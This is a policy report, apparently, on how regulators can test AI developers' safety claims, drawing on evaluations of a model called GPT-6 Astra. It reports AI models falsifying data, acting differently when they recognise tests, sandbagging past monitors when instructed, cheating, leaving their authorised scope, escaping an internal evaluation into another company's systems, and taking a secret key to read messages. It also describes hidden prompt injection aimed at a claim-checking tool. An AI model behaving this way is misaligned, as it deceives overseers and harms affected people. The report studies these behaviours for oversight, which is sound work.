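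A rough calculation suggests that good results from Astra are still some evidence, even if it behaves better when it recognises a test. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Suppose that it never did so when it recognised a test. If it recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests, its rate in the other half would be 0.34 per cent, which is still low. For the rate in unrecognised runs to be 10 per cent, it would have to have recognised more than 98 per cent of the runs.

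Apollo was more cautious. It thought the low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence either way, because awareness of testing was high and it had only three days to test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning much better than earlier models do. When told to follow an odd rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time in passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured rates of awareness are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

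Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats the people in the test as imaginary. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified its attacks this way, so some of the increase in attacks since GPT-5.6 Sol may come from awareness of being tested. But Astra's stated reasons were unreliable. It once argued that a string must be fake because it had 63 characters, when the string actually had the correct 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

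A model might fail on purpose when testers are checking a claim about what it cannot do. OpenAI reports that when researchers told Astra to fail deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can deceive testers, but it is weak evidence that the model would do so unprompted.

Questioning the model afterwards is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about cheating in its hacking tests, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Disguising the test is difficult even for specialists. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name despite measures to prevent this.

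More realistic tests still help, and testers can measure the realism. OpenAI showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Testers can also compare runs with and without signs that the model was aware of being tested. Across all tasks, Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was similar, about 57 per cent, when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown such signs. A sprint team could automate both checks.

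### Abilities that take time to find

When testers fail to find an ability or a weakness, they may have stopped too soon. In 2025, CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), its experts first thought that the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

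Testers also need more time as safeguards improve. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that AISI's experts once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. An afternoon of attacks that would have been long enough for the older models could miss a universal jailbreak in the newer ones.

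Time limits on the model matter as much as time limits on the testers. In AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so stopping each run after a day would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. A sprint could easily afford the median cost of $429, but two days would hardly have been long enough, and AISI had already spent five months building the network. Engadget reports that AISI regards even these results as a minimum estimate of the models' capabilities. AISI has also found that raising the compute limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast AI seems to be advancing.

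As with open contests, the regulator should report the effort along with the result. "The model did not solve the task in 20 runs of 48 hours each" is a claim others can check and later overturn. Testers can also plot the success rate against the time or money spent. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not found the model's limit.

A team that spends weeks improving its instructions to the model on the same tasks used for the final score may overstate what the model can do on other tasks. AISI guards against this by using separate tasks for preparation and testing.

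### What happens inside the company

OpenAI's system card contains many claims that outsiders could not check by using Astra. For example, OpenAI says that it encrypts stored copies of the model, monitors all internal use in which the model can act through tools, and paused any work that did not meet its new safeguards. Customers would notice no difference in Astra if all of these claims were false.

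Claims about training are harder still to test from outside, and they affect how the other results should be read. One of OpenAI's tests gave models nearly impossible hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system, which they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. If that is right, Astra has probably learned something general about respecting boundaries. If Astra had practised on similar traps, the same result might show only that it had learned to avoid that kind of trap. Outsiders could try new traps, but they would need the training records to establish what OpenAI did.

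Outsiders see even less of models used only inside a company, and tend to hear about them when the models' actions affect someone outside it. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems, which is how the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal evaluation and entered those systems. If a company's internal models misbehaved without harming anyone else, the company would not have to explain publicly, and outsiders would learn of the problem only through deeper access or from an employee willing to talk.

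### Rare and slow harms

A small test can easily miss a real problem. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, its monitoring software flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

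At that rate, a regulator that ran 299 similar tasks would have an 83 per cent chance of seeing no serious case. It would need nearly 4,800 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Yet if customers gave Astra a million such tasks a day, about 630 would produce serious cases. Customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff, as the company points out, so the rate for customers could be higher or lower.

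Testers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on situations where they expect them. AISI did this with Astra by basing its scenarios on earlier incidents, but as a result it could not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. The method also works best for failures that somebody has already seen. Souly and colleagues targeted one very specific kind of behaviour and think it very unlikely that they found every kind that matters.

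Slow harms are a different problem because they occur in users' lives rather than in transcripts. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by simulating long conversations with users and checking each of the model's messages against OpenAI's policies. This can reveal a message that encourages dependence, but even if every message complies, it cannot show whether a lonely person who talks to the model every night will have fewer friends in a year. Finding that out would take studies of real users over months, along with complaints and incident reports after release. A sprint could build software to sort the reports, but the evidence would still take time to collect.

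### Unsupported, false and unsafe

Because of these limits, a regulator needs to keep three findings apart: that a claim is unsubstantiated, that it is false, and that a product is unsafe. As the FTC's reasonable-basis rule recognises, an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. A product is unsafe if it creates an unacceptable risk, whatever anyone has claimed about it. These invented examples show how the findings can come apart:

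| Claim | Substantiated? | True? | Is the product safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model cannot design a virus." The developer ran no tests, but later experts agree with it. | No | Apparently | Unknown, because the claim covers one danger |
| "Our model refuses 99 per cent of requests for malware." A good test gave 99 per cent, but a much larger one gives 98.7. | Perhaps | No | Hardly different from what the developer promised |
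| "Our model refused all 500 requests in our test." The records confirm it, but most other requests get round the refusals. | Yes | Yes | No |

The last claim is the most awkward for a regulator because it is accurate and well documented but too narrow to tell customers what they want to know. The regulator could object if the advertisement gave readers a broader impression, but it would find nothing wrong by checking the claim against its evidence.

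These distinctions matter in the case of Astra. OpenAI wrote that, in its new tests, Astra was "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence included the test with the tempting shortcut. AISI then found that Astra left its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of tests ran without the product's usual filters, so the results probably differ because the tests used different situations and the models reacted differently to the simulations.

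The statement may be entirely true of OpenAI's own tests, but a reader who took it to mean that Astra stays within its task better in every setting would be wrong, on AISI's evidence. OpenAI gave readers some warning by reporting, in the same system card, an early version of AISI's test in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs. A regulator would have to decide what an ordinary reader would have understood. Neither result establishes that the product is unsafe, because neither was measured with its filters on.

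AISI warned in October 2024 that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and that still seems to apply. In September 2026, AISI described spotting new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem, Help Net Security reported.

Better science may never close the gap completely. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that a general-purpose model can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can rule out every failure. Navaie compares this to clinical trials, which cannot include every kind of patient, though rules about evidence still make claims about a drug more reliable and easier to challenge. On this view, a regulator should ask for claims that outsiders can inspect and dispute rather than issue certificates. It should also avoid announcing that a model has "passed", since most people would take that to mean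 the model is safe.

### Deep audits or cheap outside tests

If outside tests miss so much, a regulator might do better to spend its money on a few thorough audits. An auditor with internal records could check the filter settings, the training data and the tests the developer chose not to publish. Charnock and colleagues argue that with deeper access, evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities and overestimate fewer. An outside test can even do harm if a developer passes an easy one and advertises the result.

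However, audits cannot remove every limit. A model can detect an auditor's test as easily as anyone else's, and a harm that takes years to appear will not be in the company's files. Audits are also slow and need either the company's consent or a legal power, so most claims would go unchecked. Independent checks of any kind seem scarce. Navaie looked for them in ten research papers on making AI systems behave as intended and found none, though his sample was small and he judged the papers alone.

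Cheap tests are useful because one clear failure can refute a broad claim. Suppose that a regulator has 40 claims to check and that 8 are overstated. An audit costs £250,000 and exposes an overstated claim 90 per cent of the time. An outside test costs £10,000 and does so 40 per cent of the time. Auditing four claims chosen at random would cost £1 million and expose 0.7 overstated claims on average. Testing all 40 from outside would cost £400,000 and expose an average of 3.2.

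These prices and success rates are invented, but large changes to them would not alter the conclusion. At these prices, outside tests expose more overstated claims per pound than audits do if they catch at least 3.6 per cent of those claims. They should catch far more than that when the claims are about refusals or filters. When the claims are about training or internal reviews, outside tests may catch almost none, and audits are better value at nearly any price.

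The calculation also treats every overstated claim as equally serious. A regulator may reasonably spend £250,000 checking one claim about biological weapons before it spends anything on checking whether a chatbot is polite. For most other claims that outsiders can test, it makes sense to test first and use the results to choose which developers to audit. A developer whose claims pass should still face a small chance of an audit, because otherwise it would have an incentive to make its boldest claims about things outsiders cannot check.

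## Turning a prototype into a tool a regulator can rely on

At the end of a sprint, a regulator may have a tool that scored well on the hidden cases and impressed the judges. The regulator will probably still need months to find out how the tool performs on documents that nobody prepared for it, and when used by officials who didn't build it.

### Testing the tool on new cases

British regulators already have to do this with AI tools for their own staff. Four of them, including the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, share what they learn through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to DRCF (2026), several members have built simple frameworks for evaluating these tools. Staff write test questions, gather the relevant documents and prepare reference answers. They compare the tool's answers with these on criteria such as accuracy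 and correct citation, and the tool passes if it reaches a set threshold. They also test the instructions given to a language model on a second set of documents, because instructions that work on one set may fail on another.

The DRCF concedes that preparing the test material takes a lot of time and that the method works best when the requirements are easy to state. Whether evidence supports a safety claim is a harder question than most, so a regulator will probably need more cases and more expert help.

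The best new test cases for a claim-checking tool would be system cards published after the sprint, since no team could have tuned its tool to them. Two experts would mark the claims in each card without seeing the tool's results. The regulator would then run the tool alongside its ordinary work for several months without acting on the flags. During this trial, experts should also read a random sample of claims the tool did not flag. Otherwise the regulator would learn about false positives, because officials look into every flag, but not about unsupported claims the tool missed.

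Before officials rely on the tool, the regulator also needs:

- documentation that records which language model and instructions the tool uses, how often it makes each kind of mistake, and which claims it cannot handle;
- a security review by people who did not build the tool;
- an owner, meaning a named official who can correct the tool or withdraw it;
- a budget for computing, maintenance and expert time;
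- a schedule for retesting, with an extra test whenever the supplier changes the language model inside the tool.

The security review is important because the tool reads documents written by the companies under examination. A system card could contain hidden text that instructs the tool's language model to mark every claim as supported. This would be an indirect prompt injection, the same kind of attack that contestants used against AI agents in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. Reviewers should plant such instructions in test documents and check whether the tool follows them. They should also check where the tool sends confidential records. If the tool relies on a commercial model, the records could go to the developer under investigation or one of its rivals. An open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would avoid this problem, though it might make more mistakes.

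### What a flag can justify

Suppose a regulator checks 200 claims, 20 of which are unsupported. Its tool catches 90 per cent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Unsupported claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sound claims outnumber unsupported ones by nine to one, so half of the tool's flags are wrong even though it classifies about 90 per cent of each kind correctly. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about 1.1 per cent of sound claims.

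The tool would still save a lot of work. If an official needs three hours to check a claim properly, checking all 200 would take 600 hours, while checking only the 36 flagged ones would take 108. However, the regulator would overlook two unsupported claims.

A second check can make a flag much more reliable. Before the tool runs, the odds that a claim is unsupported are 1 to 9. An unsupported claim is nine times as likely as a sound one to be flagged (90 per cent against 10), so a flag raises the odds to 1 to 1. A second flag, from a check with the same error rates, would raise them to 9 to 1, but only if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. Another language model reading the same system card would probably make a mistake on the same confusing sentence. The developer's test records are a better second check because they contain information that the system card doesn't.

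A single flag from this tool is enough reason to ask the developer which test supports the flagged statement and whether the regulator may see the results. An honest company can answer in a few hours. A flag doesn't justify a penalty or a public accusation, because in this example half of the flags would be wrong. Even a correct flag may show only that the developer left its evidence out of the published documents.

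The CMA has used an AI tool in a similarly cautious way. Its agent goes through online purchases as a customer would and looks for possible breaches of consumer law, such as compulsory fees added late in a purchase. The DRCF says this work enabled the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others, and neither step is a penalty. This is good evidence that a regulator can use such a tool in practice, but the DRCF gives no error rate, and a late fee is much easier to recognise than a gap in the evidence about a dangerous ability.

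The FCA tried something similar in a short, sprint-style pilot. It used language models to play different kinds of customers and look for "sludge", meaning design that makes tasks such as cancelling a subscription hard. The models worked quickly but sometimes misread web pages, and the FCA concluded that people still had to check the results.

### What became of the greenwashing tools

After the 2023 greenwashing sprint, the FCA let participants keep their access to its Digital Sandbox so that they could continue developing their prototypes. Three years later, the clearest public record is of ImpactScope's Greenwashing Identifier, which won an award for its original use of technology to verify product claims.

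*Greenwashing Identifier (GWI)* (Dike, 2026), an entry in a software directory, describes a tool that screens company reports, news articles and social media for environmental claims that may be misleading, and keeps a tamper-resistant record of its analysis. The entry lists it as available to banks, investors and regulators, with the price on request. The tool is meant to help people decide which claims to review first, without replacing their judgement. That is a sensible role for such a tool, but the entry names no regulator that uses it.

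IRCAI's *GWI Greenwashing identifier* (2025), a profile from an AI research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, describes ImpactScope's tool as developed "in consultation with" regulators from the FCA and three other bodies, including the Central Bank of Bahrain. This doesn't show that any of them have used it. The centre also chose the tool for its 2025 list of 100 promising AI projects, but neither the consultation nor the listing shows how often the tool is wrong.

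The other winners are harder to trace. Even at the time, Sustainable Investor's *Regulators Turn to Tech to Tackle Greenwashing* named only the four that won awards for finding greenwashing and left out ImpactScope.

A limited search found no regulator that had adopted any of the winning tools, and no independent evaluation of their accuracy. Regulators don't always announce the software they use, so some may have adopted one quietly. But a regulator planning a sprint on AI safety claims should not assume that a prize will lead to a working tool.

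### The FCA's AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing, a longer FCA programme, covers the stage that sprints leave out. It is for financial firms that have a mature proof of concept and expect to put it on the market soon. Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the FCA wants to help firms out of "POC paralysis", in which they run one pilot after another without launching anything.

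Each firm goes through three phases: discovery, validation of its testing framework, and testing of the AI system, which includes a shared evaluation. The FCA provides regulatory advice, and its technical partner is Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing.

The first group, which joined in October 2025, was Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. In April 2026, the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (again with Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS. Their projects include support for people making investments, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents, and money laundering detection. The second group was due to finish testing by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. It also promised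 a separate report on good and poor practice with AI in finance for later in 2026.

The programme tests AI systems as firms use them, rather than developers' safety claims. Towers explains that the FCA looks at a firm's whole AI system, of which the underlying model is only one part, along with the controls on inputs and outputs, the people who supervise the system and the setting where the firm uses it. If a bank built a chatbot on a commercial model, live testing might show that the chatbot gives customers bad advice, but not whether the model's developer had good evidence for its system card. Firms also apply to take part and receive support, so the FCA learns little about companies that would rather avoid scrutiny.

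A regulator could nevertheless put its own claim-checking tool through the same phases. In discovery, it would establish which decisions the tool should inform and what could go wrong. It would then agree the test cases and acceptable error rates with outside experts before letting officials try the tool on real claims. The second group's timetable of roughly nine months, from April to the end of the year, is probably a better guide to the time needed than the length of any sprint.

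### Singapore's accreditation of testers

A regulator that cannot check every flag itself may want to hire a testing company, and needs to know which ones are competent. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* will assess companies that test applications built on generative AI. The foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the regulator behind the country's two red-teaming contests.

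The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the programme on 18 May 2026, with a launch planned by the third quarter. At the end of August, the foundation still described the launch as "expected" that quarter and was inviting companies to express interest. It is unclear whether the programme has opened since.

Applicants will have to show that their tests meet guidelines such as the starter kit IMDA published in January, which covers five main risks of applications built on language models. The foundation will also examine each company's track record, finances, capacity and declared range of services. It will charge no fee. Companies will have to reapply every 12 months, which suits a field where methods go out of date quickly.

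The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) quotes two testers who think current standards are uneven. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing company Vulcan, said many testers may only run public question sets or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system, which he considered inadequate without tests designed for the particular application. His complaint is plausible, though Vulcan has expressed interest in accreditation and would gain from a scheme that set it apart from weaker rivals.

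The foundation says accreditation confirms a company's competence within a defined scope but does not guarantee that any AI system is safe. An accredited company's assessment will not cover later updates, new risks or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software.

Advai, PwC, Ernst & Young and other companies expressed interest. Because so few specialists are available, one company could easily build a regulator's tools, advise a developer and test that developer's claims. A regulator should ask about such connections even if the company is accredited.

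### From a flag to an audit or a penalty

If a developer cannot answer the regulator's question, the regulator's next step depends on the law. Some regulators, such as the European Commission under the EU AI Act, can formally demand information. New laws in Illinois and California also give audits a larger role.

| Law | Main requirement | Date | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must pay for an independent audit every year | From 1 January 2028 | A redacted copy of the auditor's report |
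| California SB 813 | A state agency must set criteria for designating verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 | Annual reports on the organisations' methods |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the state | From 1 January 2029 | Auditors' details and reports of misconduct |

The Illinois law is the most useful for checking safety claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. These summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software that now has to search a 200-page system card could instead compare the summary with the developer's other statements. However, the Act does not specify a format, so a regulator might receive a different one from each company.

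The annual audit covers everything in the same section of the Act, including the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A state official could therefore send the auditor a list of flagged claims before the audit begins. The Act does not require the auditor to examine them, but an auditor who ignored a specific and well-documented doubt would be expected to explain why. Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take copies.

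The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If they ask for the report itself, the Act still allows the developer to redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. The officials may therefore have to use other legal powers to read the page that would settle a doubtful claim.

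Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California's SB 53, statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A flag doesn't prove bad faith or carelessness, but if officials wrote to a developer about an unsupported claim and the developer kept repeating it without checking, the letter could help show that the developer was no longer acting reasonably.

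In California, by contrast, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must describe the tests, technology and methods they intend to use, which could include a tool from a sprint. The law does not require any developer to hire one of them, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. A California official who doubts a developer's claim could suggest such a review but could not use SB 813 to order one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider an audit done under a recognised standard, but the audit will not decide the case.

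From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of companies' compliance with California's AI rules to register first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A sprint team that turned its prototype into an auditing business might therefore need to register. Auditors must also state what they could not assess and describe any important gaps in their evidence or access. A regulator should require the same from the makers of a claim-checking tool. The law requires auditors to give their reports to the company they audited, not to the state, so a bad result could stay private unless another law required the company to disclose it.

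### Developers who write for the tool

When developers reword their system cards to avoid a published tool's flags, some of the changes will be improvements. Suppose the tool flags the claim "Our model refuses 99 per cent of requests for malware" because the developer tested only English requests. The developer could test other languages or add "in English" to the sentence. Either way, readers would get a more accurate claim.

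The developer could also write "Our model is highly resistant to misuse", which is too vague to test. Or it could cite an appendix that looks relevant but describes an older model. Either change might remove the flag and leave readers worse informed. The regulator can catch some vague claims by tracking the share of each developer's claims that the tool marks as not checkable. If that share doubles after the tool becomes public, an official should compare the old and new versions.

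Keeping the tool's rules secret would be a weak defence against gaming over time. Developers would see which of their claims drew questions and could gradually work out the rules, and staff who move between regulators and companies could take knowledge of them along. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the tool.

Changing the test cases regularly works better for tools that query a model than for tools that read documents. If the regulator draws new requests from a large private pool each time, a developer that trains its model to refuse last year's requests gains little. New cases do much less to stop a developer from rewording a document to satisfy the tool's rules, because it can do that without knowing the cases. Writing new cases is also expensive, and the regulator has to repeat some old ones privately to compare results from year to year.

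Retesting can show whether the gaming has worked. In the earlier example, the tool missed two unsupported claims among the 164 it did not flag. Suppose developers learn to disguise their claims and the tool now catches only half of the 20 unsupported ones. It still wrongly flags 18 sound claims, so it raises 28 flags and leaves 172 claims unflagged, 10 of them unsupported. The drop in flags could easily be mistaken for better behaviour by developers.

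Experts who read a random sample of 50 of the unflagged claims would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding three or more unsupported ones. At the tool's original error rates, there would have been only two to find. A larger sample would give the regulator a better chance of noticing the change, but each additional claim would take three hours to check.

The regulator should publish the standard of evidence it expects so that developers can meet it. It can open the code to independent experts, keep the test cases private and replace them often, and pay experts to regularly read claims the tool did not flag. Companies should be free to use the tool on their own drafts. But a firm that helps a developer prepare its evidence should not also audit that evidence, and in California AB 1405 will bar registered auditors from evaluating their own work.
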